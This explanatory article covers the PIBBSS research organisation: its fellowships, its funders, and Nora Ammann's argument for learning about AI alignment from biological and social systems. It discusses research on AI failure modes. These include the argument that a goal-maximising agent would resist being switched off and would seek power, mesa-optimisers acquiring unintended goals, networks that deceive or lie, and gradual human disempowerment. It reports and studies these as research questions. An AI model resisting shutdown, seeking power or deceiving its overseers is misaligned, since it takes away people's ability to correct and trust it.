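# PIBBSS and Nora Ammann's case for learning about AI alignment from biological and social systems

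## How PIBBSS began, whom it recruits and who funds it

Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) is a non-profit organisation that recruits researchers from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and other fields to work on AI safety. Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded it in 2021. In its first call for applicants, for the summer of 2022, PIBBSS sought researchers to study what biological and social systems can teach people about designing beneficial AI. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but still calls its main programme the PIBBSS Fellowship.

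AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what people intend. Developers build a modern AI model by training a large neural network on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so the model can pick up a goal that matches the intended one in every test but differs from it in other situations. To find such faults, researchers have to train networks, measure them and examine their internal workings. This is the daily work of machine learning, the field in which most alignment researchers were trained.

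Other sciences have studied intelligent behaviour for much longer, in animals, brains, markets and institutions. In its 2024 call, PIBBSS described its founding idea as an "epistemic bet" that parallels between natural and artificial systems can explain key parts of the alignment problem. Without help, such ideas spread slowly between fields. An ecologist has usually never heard of alignment and gains nothing in an academic career by working on it. An alignment researcher would need years to learn enough ecology to borrow from it. PIBBSS set out to fund ways of bringing the two kinds of researcher together.

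### Founding and leadership

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, introduced the fellowship on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field publishes and argues. He helped with the writing but did not organise the programme. *PIBBSS* (2022), Ammann's index of forum posts about the organisation, dates his post to 18 December 2021. Ammann and TJ, who posts as "particlemania", ran the first fellowship in the summer of 2022. In its call, PIBBSS named three partners: Charles University in Prague, through its Center for Theoretical Study, and two groups concerned with threats to humanity's survival, one Swiss and one at Stanford.

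Ammann trained in political theory, complex systems and philosophy of science, a mix close to the one she looked for in others. She directed PIBBSS until 2024. On 1 July of that year, she announced in *New Executive Team and Board* that she was leaving for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. She joined as a technical specialist. According to *Nora Ammann*, a profile on the site of MATS (another training programme for alignment researchers), she now runs Safeguarded AI, which has about £60 million to build mathematical tools for verifying software, microelectronics and control systems.

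Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić took over as a two-person executive team. Teixeira, who had joined less than a year earlier from the AI safety company Conjecture, led the research. Nešić continued to run operations, as he had since autumn 2022. PIBBSS also set up a board with Ammann as president. Its other members included Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a former fellow.

### The fellowship

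The first fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from mid-June to early September 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. PIBBSS described the set-up in a review that December. Each fellow had research experience in a science or a branch of philosophy and worked with an established alignment researcher on a single project. Fellows received $3,000 a month and money for travel, and could work remotely or from a shared office in Prague.

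Under the original plan, mentors proposed the projects, on the assumption that a researcher willing to spend part of a summer on an idea probably sees promise in it. The fellow, who knew the other field well, was there to catch analogies that were only superficially sound. One proposed project drew on ecology. Tropical rainforests are rich in energy and hold many species, many of which feed in fairly simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several of them are versatile foragers with something more like general intelligence. The project asked whether this pattern holds in deserts, mountains and seas, and whether existing models of energy flow can explain it. If they can, the same models might help settle a dispute about whether abundant computing power will favour many specialised AI services or a few general-purpose agents.

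Most of these people knew little about AI risk, so a reading group met for six weeks before the fellowship opened. The first of two retreats, outside Oxford at the start of the summer, offered introductions to AI risk, lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and sessions on telling a sound analogy from a false one. At the second, near Prague a few weeks before the end, the fellows presented their work and practised "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for the claim their disagreement depends on. One question they tried it on was whether representations play a different kind of role in human thought than in the cognition of single cells. Between the retreats, the fellows had weekly check-ins and heard a talk by an outside speaker roughly every two weeks.

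Afterwards, the organisers wanted more machine-learning instruction and fewer fellows without graduate-level research experience, because those fellows had struggled with so little structure. PIBBSS has otherwise kept the format and has run a fellowship every summer since. The 2026 summer fellowship took place in London from June to September and offered $4,000 a month and help with housing. The first winter fellowship, advertised for about 20 researchers, runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027 and offers $3,000 a month, accommodation, meals on working days and a return flight.

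Selection for Cape Town began with a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, followed by rounds of interviews. Each applicant's project and mentor were worked out together during the interviews, so applicants did not need to bring a project of their own and no longer had to pick one from a mentor's list. The programme is aimed at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. PIBBSS counts more than 73 alumni.

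### Affiliates, residents and postdocs

Three months is a short time to learn a new field and contribute to it. In the 2022 review, the organisers were already considering a second programme, of six months or more, for people who could pursue this kind of research independently. They opened applications for "research affiliates" on 10 October 2023, and the first cohort worked in early 2024. Unlike fellows, who take on a project with a mentor, affiliates develop their own research direction. They have a research manager to talk to and a retreat every quarter.

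The Principles of Intelligence home page, *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*, gives the terms as 6 to 12 months at $6,000 to $10,000 a month. That fits a 2024 fundraising appeal, in which PIBBSS put the cost of one affiliate at about $50,000 for six months. PIBBSS had six affiliates at the time and paired them with experienced machine-learning engineers, because senior theorists who move into alignment tend to get stuck when they have to turn an idea into an experiment.

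PIBBSS has recruited affiliates partly by scouting. In the summer of 2024 it hired three researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics to set technical priorities and begin the search for candidates. It was more interested in people who would open new lines of research than in adding staff to lines that already had leaders. Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 papers, many on complex systems, is an example of how this could work. Rosas had seen only engineers building bigger models and "hand-wavy discussions" of policy in AI. A PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 changed that impression, and Rosas became an affiliate.

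The newer programmes lean towards mathematics. With Iliad, a group that promotes mathematical work on alignment, PIBBSS piloted a six-week residency in London for researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Iliad's *Announcing* describes the two programmes that replaced it in 2026: a month-long taught course called the Intensive, and a three-month mentored fellowship run with PrincInt. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The posts are in the mathematics of interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations.

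### Who was invited and who came

The 2022 call listed ten fields "and more". The table shows them alongside the organisers' approximate breakdown of the 20 fellows by background.

| Area | Fields named in the 2022 call | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | none | 5 |
| Physics and complex systems | statistical mechanics | 4 |
| Brain and mind | neuroscience, cognitive science | 4 |
| Biology | evolutionary biology, ecology | 3 |
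| Economics | political economy | 2 |
| Society, law, language and media | sociology, legal theory, linguistics, media studies | 1 (computational social science) |
| Chemistry | none | 1 |

Half of the ten fields deal with how people trade, govern, judge and talk to one another. About three of the 20 fellows came from those fields. Philosophers were the largest group, though the call had not listed philosophy.

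Judging from the applicants, the organisers thought they had done particularly well with philosophy, physics and the brain sciences, and passably with biology and computational social science. They thought they had "underperformed" with what they called the theoretical social sciences, such as legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology, and saw this as a missed opportunity. Stricter or looser selection would not have fixed the shortage, because too few of these scholars had applied. The call for applications had either not reached them or not persuaded them.

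The first cohort had only three social scientists, which matters for an organisation with "social systems" in its name. Courts, firms and central banks are all arrangements for getting powerful agents to act on someone else's behalf, and the people who study them professionally are mostly lawyers, economists and political theorists. The cohort could therefore test the biological half of the founding question much better than the social half.

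Later years partly corrected this. Weil came as a fellow in 2023 and worked on legal liability for AI harms. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work together, now supports a track within the fellowship. The foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* includes reducing the risks that arise when many AI systems interact among the track's aims. But the list of fields for Cape Town starts with mathematics. It still includes political and economic theory, linguistics and media studies, though it no longer names sociology or legal theory. Taking the residency and the Toronto posts into account as well, the organisation seems to have grown more in formal fields than in social ones since 2022.

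### Who pays

PIBBSS's first funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's long-term future. The fund's report *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), which covers the second half of that year, lists $305,000 for the first fellowship. PIBBSS was then a project with no legal entity of its own, and the grant went through the charity EA Switzerland.

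In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, recommended $239,000 for PIBBSS's summer fellowship. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving (UC Santa Cruz, *Open call*, 2026). Later in 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $186,000 for PIBBSS's general support, routed through Epistea, a Czech non-profit. The fund asks a panel of evaluators how to distribute money from a few donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

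By 2024 PIBBSS wanted to grow, and it appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where donors back projects in public. It proposed three budgets. The smallest, $1.2 million, would cover one year, ten fellows and four technical staff. The main request, $3 million, would cover 18 months, 20 fellows and an average of seven technical staff. The largest, $5.1 million, would cover two years, with a cohort of 20 fellows in each. One more fellow would cost about $30,000, of which three months' stipend at the 2022 rate would make up only $9,000. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000, the minimum for the appeal to go ahead, and left the rest to other donors.

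Much larger sums arrived in 2025. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three grants, dated April 2025 and totalling $1,686,290, that Open Philanthropy recommended for the fellowship. Then the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,014,000, this time to a charity called Principles of Intelligence. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), $994,000 of this was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add a dollar for every dollar that PIBBSS raised elsewhere by 30 June 2026, up to that limit. Evaluators on the fund's "Freedom" track accounted for $1,002,000 of the recommendation and those on its main track for $12,000. The fund's procedure allows such a split because it favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

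Excluding the matching pledge, these grants total about $2.46 million. Open Philanthropy recommended more than three-quarters of that in two awards, both for the fellowship. The affiliates and the in-house research therefore had to rely more on general support, which has come in smaller amounts or with conditions. Gavin Leech, a donor who has volunteered on the admissions team, wrote on the Manifund page while the matching offer was open that PIBBSS usually has less than a year's money in hand, although it backs speculative work that takes years to produce results.

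## Ammann's argument for studying existing forms of intelligence

Ammann made the argument behind this spending in a LessWrong post on 23 August 2022, as the first fellowship was ending. The post belongs to *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, a loose series on what kind of problem alignment is and which ways of studying it look promising.

Ammann's argument begins with the problem that alignment researchers worry chiefly about AI systems that do not exist yet, so they cannot test them the way medical researchers test a new drug on patients. She calls this the problem of "epistemic access". It limits what researchers can learn with the usual methods of science and engineering, though how much is disputed now that AI models have improved so much.

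Shimi, who wrote the fellowship's introduction, treats the same difficulty as one of several. In Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, he lists assumptions that scientists normally rely on without noticing. One is that they have direct access to what they study. Another, boundedness, is that they can estimate the limits of what they are dealing with. A bridge designer can estimate the most traffic and wind the bridge will face, but Shimi finds no limit except the laws of physics on how forcefully an AI might act on the world. Other sciences have had to manage without one or another of these assumptions, but he thinks alignment researchers have to manage without all of them at once.

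So researchers must learn from something other than the system they care about. Ammann pictures all possible forms of intelligent behaviour as a mostly unexplored space that includes future AI. She names three strategies for exploring it. Tinkering starts from the AI people already know how to build, idealisation from perfectly rational agents that exist only in theory, and intelligence-in-the-wild from the intelligent systems found in nature and society.

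### Three strategies

Tinkering means training current machine-learning systems, seeing how they fail and trying out repairs. Most AI safety research is of this kind. One example is iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI model, developers train a new model to give equally good answers unaided, and the cycle repeats with the stronger model. Ammann classified this as tinkering only tentatively, because it also involves a good deal of idealised reasoning. Tinkerers get their evidence from real neural networks, but they can only experiment on systems that people can already build, and a repair that works on those may fail in a much more capable system.

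Researchers who use idealisation start from a theory of perfect reasoning, such as decision theory, and ask how an agent that followed it without limit would behave. For example, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score for some goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off if that would stop it from reaching the goal. This is true of almost any goal and any hardware. Such conclusions do not depend on a particular technology, so they might still apply if neural networks are replaced. But nobody can check them against an ideal agent. Real systems have limited memory and time, and may have no single goal to maximise.

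With intelligence-in-the-wild, researchers study organisms, brains, markets or institutions as proxy systems for AI they cannot yet examine. Ammann thought this the rarest strategy in alignment research, and PIBBSS exists to encourage it. In one of her examples, the alignment researcher Andrew Critch drew on an old argument in sociology about whether social structures or personal choices explain what people do. Applied to AI, the argument draws attention to harm that a network of companies and machines might cause even if none of them intends it. Like tinkering, this strategy supplies evidence about real systems, many of them far older and better studied than any neural network. But these systems are made of different materials from AI and came about in different ways, so a finding about ants, for example, may not apply to AI.

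Ammann calls the strategy a bet, and compares a research field to an investor who diversifies because nobody knows which investments will pay off. In *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, she adds that researchers should be suspicious of any one analogy or proxy, but trust a point more if several of them converge on it. This works best when the proxies can go wrong independently. Brains and markets are not fully independent, since evolution shaped human brains and humans run markets. If the two agree, the reason could be their shared history rather than a general feature of intelligence.

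### Realism about intelligence

People can learn about AI from ants only if ants and AI have something in common. Ammann defended this assumption in a further post, on 21 October 2022. Her position, which she calls "realism" about intelligence, is that intelligent behaviour is a natural phenomenon that people can observe and explain, and that some of the same principles govern it in different materials and at different scales. Someone who thinks "intelligence" is a loose label for many unrelated abilities will expect much less from the strategy.

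Shimi had used a book about aliens, Arik Kershenbaum's *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, to make the idea plausible. Kershenbaum argues that evolution constrains function more tightly than form, because function depends less on the details of the environment. Insects, birds and bats, for example, all fly with very different wings. Even without an alien to examine, a zoologist therefore has a better chance of predicting how aliens behave than what they look like. The case of AI is similar in that the evidence is also missing. But Kershenbaum's argument assumes that natural selection produced the aliens, which nobody can assume about an AI, so it carries over only if training constrains function in some similar way.

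*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection as a guide to advanced AI, discusses a blunt version of this worry, that people who expect an AI to want power are projecting the drives of an evolved animal onto a machine. One reply is that power and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them even if nothing like natural selection shaped it. This reply uses idealisation, which here makes up for a gap in the study of existing intelligence.

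Ammann's argument draws on Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon observed that systems with different internal structures can do the same job in the same environment. From this Ammann takes two conditions for a usable analogy. The two systems must be functionally equivalent, and researchers must be able to ignore how each is built without losing what explains the behaviour they are studying. Electricity meets both conditions. Maxwell's equations hold for current from a nuclear plant and for current from a windmill, so an electrician doesn't need to know where it came from. Ammann thinks intelligence is a similarly robust abstraction. This is the weakest step in the argument. Physicists have equations that justify ignoring the source of a current, but nobody has comparable ones for intelligence, and the research is partly meant to find out whether they exist.

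Ammann's argument works even if the parallels are imperfect. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, which fit the theory fully, from marginal cases, which fit it only partly. Ammann expects intelligence to have paradigm and marginal cases too, and wants to know what makes a case marginal.

Her main example of the approach is the laboratory of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University. Levin defines intelligence as competence at reaching a goal despite changing circumstances, which does not require a brain. Cells that build a body can qualify, since they often produce the right anatomy even after something disturbs them. His group studies the electrical signals that help to control the shape of tissues and organs, and applies the results in biomedicine and in robots made from living cells. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe a field called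 Diverse Intelligence, whose members study organisms, robots, cyborgs and artificial systems side by side. People outside alignment are therefore testing the assumption PIBBSS depends on, that intelligent systems share common principles, although the field's existence does not prove that they do.

Comparisons between organisms and AI systems can mislead because the word "agent" has several meanings. In July 2023 Ammann summarised a paper by Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, who separates four of them. A minimal agent does things, unlike a stone, which only has things happen to it. An intelligent agent adjusts its behaviour flexibly to circumstances. A rational agent chooses as if it were maximising something, and an intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires. A bacterium that swims towards food is at least a minimal agent, but few people would credit it with desires. Someone who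 argues that AI models will want things because they are agents, as bacteria are, has switched from the minimal sense of the word to the intentional one.

### The research map

In 2022 Ammann and TJ asked the fellowship's mentors what they most wanted to learn from other fields and sorted the answers into a map with six clusters. The table pairs each cluster with a question adapted from project proposals, fellows' work and posts from that year.

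| Cluster | A question of this kind |
|---|---|
| Understanding and interpreting minds and cognition | Can a theory of learning by reward explain how people learn from praise and criticism? |
| Safe interfaces to human preferences | How easily could a future AI corrupt the preferences it is supposed to serve? |
| Processes of knowledge production and reflection | How does a language gain new concepts and still stay stable enough to be useful? |
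| Social and economic coordination | Why do markets still provide things people value, when firms are chasing profit? |
| Evolutionary selection for X | Did evolution favour robust organisms, or are robust designs simply easy to find? |
| Information and goals in autonomous behaviour | Can the mathematics of changing systems show which of them are pursuing goals? |

TJ raised the question about robustness. Organisms keep working despite many mutations, and biologists have two explanations. Robust designs may be so common among possible designs that even a random search would usually find one. Or mutations and environmental shocks may have weeded out the fragile designs. TJ wanted a fellow to find out what justified each explanation and to express the best ideas mathematically. The same uncertainty applies to the search for a good neural network. If networks that are robust and accept correction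 are common, ordinary training may find one without much help, but if they are rare, developers will have to build selection pressure for those traits into training.

Ammann expects more from some analogies than from others. Some will only suggest a new question. Where people understand one system much better than another, an analogy between them can also show researchers where to look. For example, biologists' knowledge of evolution might guide research on how cultures evolve. The most ambitious use of analogies is in design. Ammann wonders, for instance, whether government policies against monopolies could inspire ways to make machine-learning systems more robust.

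### Evolution as a model of training

The best-known analogy of this kind is older than PIBBSS. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to explain how an AI might acquire a goal its developers did not choose.

Evolution works as a search process in which, over many generations, genes spread if they help their carriers leave more surviving descendants. In humans, this process produced appetites and attachments, such as sexual desire and love of one's children, that usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time. It did not make humans care about leaving descendants above all else. Humans also became able to plan, and they plan for the things they want. Contraception later changed the conditions by letting people have sex without having children, and many people who understand natural selection choose to have few children or none.

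Training a neural network is also a search. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a score. The score corresponds to reproductive fitness, and the finished network to the human. If the network becomes able to plan, it might plan for something that was only correlated with a high score during training. A network that plans is itself carrying out a search, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser.

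For the inference to hold, training has to share four features with evolution:

- It selects on results and does not install a goal directly.
- It can produce something capable of pursuing goals.
- More than one goal fits the results during training, so selection does not settle which goal takes hold.
- The finished system later meets conditions in which those goals lead to different behaviour.

Evolution and AI training also differ greatly. Mutations are random, and selection keeps those that help, whereas a training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score. AI developers can choose the data, test a half-trained network, look inside it and start again, but nobody did any of this for evolution. Evolution also acted on genes, which do not contain an adult's knowledge or opinions, while training acts on the weights, which hold everything the network has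 learned.

Perhaps the strongest published objection, by alignment researcher Quintin Pope, is based on this contrast between genes and weights. His 2023 LessWrong post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, was aimed at a prediction by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, rather than at PIBBSS. Soares expects that an AI's abilities will leap ahead at some point and its alignment will not keep up. People who find this plausible often point to humans, whose abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

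Pope explains the sudden growth in human abilities by distinguishing two levels of learning. Evolution slowly adjusted the genes that shape the brain and its reward system. Each brain learned much faster, from a lifetime of experience, but most of what it learned was lost when its owner died. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, it accumulated and their abilities grew quickly. AI developers can't produce a similar jump by preserving learning that was being lost, because their algorithms already work directly on what the network knows. In Pope's view, training a network is more like raising one person than evolving a species.

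The contraception example is also a poor match for what it was meant to illustrate, a single network that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. People alive today have similar genes to their distant ancestors but grew up with different experiences, which makes them more like separate networks trained on different data.

Pope's objection greatly weakens evolution as evidence of how likely or how sudden such a failure would be. It does not rule out the failure, which researchers can look for directly in neural networks. Lauro Langosco and colleagues did so in 2022, with an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent and the game were simple, but the result does not depend on any resemblance between training and evolution.

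PIBBSS's founders had asked for this sort of scrutiny. Ammann wrote in October 2022 that an analogy can only start an investigation, which eventually needs experiments or mathematics, and that researchers may learn more from the places where the analogy fails. The fellowship's first announcement warned that shallow analogies, which the fellows were meant to catch, might confuse the field. By that standard, Pope's post is a contribution. But if failed analogies are as welcome as sound ones, few results can count against the strategy. A fairer test is how much effort the strategy takes. On that test, PIBBSS itself has reported some bad news, since its first fellows found insights from evolutionary theory hard to transfer to deep learning.

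### Economies, cultures and states

Ammann's question about markets concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. Profit is a rough measure of how well a firm serves its customers. Firms pursue it relentlessly, yet markets still supply people with food and clothes. To show what a complete failure would look like, Ammann adapted an idea from the blogger Scott Alexander and imagined two firms run by AI. One makes mining machines. The other buys them, mines iron and sells it to the first firm, which uses it to make more machines. Both firms' profits rise, but no human benefits.

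*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Ammann and three others, also warns of an economy that no longer needs people, among other dangers. It makes a fuller case for the social sciences than Ammann's 2022 posts did, though it is not a PIBBSS product and she had stopped running the organisation six months earlier. The posts use markets mainly as a proxy for AI, while the paper is concerned with economies, cultures and states in their own right, as systems that people already struggle to keep serving human interests and that AI is now entering.

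People steer these systems openly when they vote, campaign or choose what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because the systems cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a government that treats them badly enough may lose its revenue or its army. Even an idea or a fashion needs people willing to repeat it, which limits how far a culture can drift from what its members can tolerate.

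Kulveit, Ammann and colleagues expect this hold to weaken as AI takes over the work. If wages shrink, people have less power as customers, and firms have less reason to make what people need. If AI systems write and spread much of a culture, ideas that are bad for people can spread in it more easily. A state that can tax AI-run companies and police its streets with machines has less to fear from its citizens. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their rulers depend less on taxpayers and often answer to them less.

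Losses in one system make it harder to recover in the others. Rich companies that employ few people can still lobby governments, and a public that gets its news and companionship from AI may not object. This can happen without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. Each decision to replace a person with a cheaper machine may be sensible for whoever makes it, and a firm or country that holds back risks falling behind its competitors.

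This reasoning avoids Pope's objection because it does not require a neural network to resemble a market or a state. It rests instead on the claim that votes and property rights will lose much of their force once nobody depends on the people who hold them. The oil states support that claim only in part. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one, but its government still relied on Norwegians to staff its offices and army.

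## What the fellowships and affiliates produced

PIBBSS first tried out Ammann's strategy in the summer of 2022, when 20 fellows tried to bring ideas from their own fields into alignment. That December, PIBBSS estimated that 6 to 10 of them had made interesting progress on a promising line of research and that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk. The organisers thought the summer had significantly affected 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment beforehand. Ten of the 14 mentors filled in a survey, and eight of them said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative.

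All of these figures come from the programme's organisers, who were applying for money to run it again. They did not say what counted as interesting progress. They reported no comparison group, such as strong applicants they had turned down, so readers cannot tell how many of the 12 would have entered AI safety anyway. The four mentors who skipped the survey may have been less satisfied than the ten who answered.

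### What carried over into alignment

The organisers' breakdown by research area is more informative than the totals, partly because some of it is unflattering. In it, "prosaic alignment" means research that assumes advanced AI will be an extension of current machine learning. The numbers are approximate.

| Research area | Fellows | Projects | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | What agency, goals and optimisation are |
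| Complex systems | 4 | 3 | How adaptive behaviour arises in systems of many parts |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired AI | 2 | 2 | How minds work, and whether a digital one could have moral status |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | How trained networks might learn human values, or learn to deceive |
| Applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Experiments on machine-learning systems |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | How AI affects what people know |

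Half of the 18 projects were in agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds. The organisers judged that roughly half of those, four or five, gained momentum. They gave no such figure for projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment, but progress there was more uneven and the mentors were less excited by the results.

The organisers' explanation was that philosophers and complexity scientists already study agency and optimisation in much the same terms as alignment researchers, so fellows from those fields needed only a little guidance towards the questions that matter for AI. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to deep learning must first work out what in a neural network corresponds to a gene or a population, and the organisers thought that nobody understood such correspondences well enough. Most of the prosaic projects that did gain momentum belonged to fellows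 who already knew machine learning.

That last finding may mean that the imported ideas were good but needed someone to translate them, or that the results came mostly from the fellows' machine-learning skills. Five projects are too few to tell which. The theoretical projects' better record should also count for less, because a theory of agency rarely faces an experiment within 12 weeks that could disprove it. The organisers expected such work to help with AI safety only indirectly.

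Little of the research was public by the end of the year, and the organisers said this was perhaps the main thing to improve. Fellows with academic careers had reason to wait until they could publish a paper, even though a forum post would have let others criticise the idea sooner. When a reader asked why the review did not link to the research it praised, the organisers replied that some teams were still working or had submitted manuscripts to journals, some worried about spreading hazardous information, and some had only meant to inform their mentor. These explanations are reasonable, but outsiders still had very little evidence by which to judge the first cohort.

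### Later cohorts

In 2023 each fellow had to report on their project at the start, middle and end of the summer and present it at a symposium. In *Retrospective* (2024), Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić credited the reports with increasing the amount and quality of written work. The 18 fellows had on average about three years more research experience than the first cohort, and were typically finishing a doctorate or in a postdoctoral post. The retrospective describes every fellow's project, although one fellow submitted nothing in writing.

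Some of these projects followed the founding idea closely. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, looked for abilities that groups of language models have and a single stronger model lacks. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that work out a community's rules by watching who obeys and who breaks them, and published the work with Tan Zhi-Xuan in 2024. But applying ideas from other fields to machine learning was still hard. One fellow reported that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability, and that some might be useless there.

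PIBBSS reported that its 2024 fellows were again more senior, that more of their work was close to publication, and that more projects dealt with present-day machine learning. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were pretty or somewhat likely to want to mentor again. Mentors had answered different questions in 2022, so the two surveys cannot show a trend. One mentor called a piece of interpretability work "a 70th percentile paper". Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into separate features. Clarke found that the features are not independent and that some occur together far more often than others. Mentors and fellows still wanted more technical support for experiments.

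Fellows and affiliates did publish papers, though often slowly. A 2022 fellowship project on how motivation shapes lifelong learning appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024. In its appeal for donations, PIBBSS also listed two affiliates' workshop paper on lying in language models. It named the UK's AI Security Institute and the safety teams of Anthropic and OpenAI among its alumni's employers, but did not say how many alumni had gone to each.

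Ammann's own assessment was less positive than the retrospectives. In a comment under Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), she wrote that after the first two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". There is less evidence about the most recent cohorts. Ammann's index of posts, which runs to January 2026, includes a retrospective for each of the first three summers but none for 2025. The 2026 summer cohort finished only in September.

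### Belief states in a small transformer

Kidd highlighted Adam Shai's work on interpretability, Martín Soto's on decision theory and Gabriel Weil's on liability. Shai's is the best known. PIBBSS called it the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Shai, an experimental neuroscientist who had worked at Stanford, was an affiliate at the time and later founded the research organisation Simplex.

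Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, began with computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It specifies what a predictor must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. The paper applies it to hidden Markov models, which are simple machines for producing sequences. At each step the machine emits a visible symbol and moves from one hidden state to another, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the rules but cannot see the state can hold only a belief, meaning a probability for each state. After each symbol *x*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

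$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the row of current probabilities. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that the machine, starting in one given state, emits *x* and moves to another. The bold 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then the result of a coin flip, and repeats. Its states are Zero, One and Flip, named for what the machine is about to do. An observer who arrives at a random moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1.

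| State before | Belief | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | State after | New belief in that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | One | 0 |
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Flip | 2/3 |
| Flip | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero | 1/3 |

The products add up to 1/2, the overall chance of seeing a 1. Dividing each product by 1/2 gives the last column. The observer now thinks a coin flip is twice as likely to come next as a 0.

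An observer's belief about the machine's state contains more information than the odds for the next symbol. An observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that the machine is in Flip. One who has seen 1 and then 0 thinks it is equally likely to be in Zero or One. Both give even odds on the next symbol, but the first is certain that the symbol after that will be 0, while the second expects a 1 there with probability 3/4. A predictor that kept only the next-symbol odds would lose information it needs one step later.

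For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a machine with three hidden states and three symbols. Every belief about the machine's state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state, and this machine's possible beliefs form a fractal. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, only to predict the next symbol. They fed it every possible input and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A linear regression from those 64 numbers to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal.

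A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that are not there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it became a blob when they shuffled which belief went with which input. They also trained a network on a process in which many different beliefs give the same next-symbol odds. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol odds much less well (0.31). In that network, however, the researchers could read the beliefs only by combining all the layers.

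### Follow-up work and large language models

The 2024 experiments used machines with at most five hidden states and did not test whether the network relied on the beliefs that the regression found. Researchers have since worked on both limits. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer builds its beliefs. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier symbols at once. The network instead added up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight on those further back, and a later stage then brought the total closer to the true belief.

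Two other groups found problems with the evidence. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained small transformers on four-state machines and could read beliefs from them only about as well as from untrained copies. Reading beliefs from a record of the last four symbols worked as well or better. So a good fit does not prove that a network has learned to track beliefs, although the gradual improvement in Shai's experiment suggests that training did contribute there.

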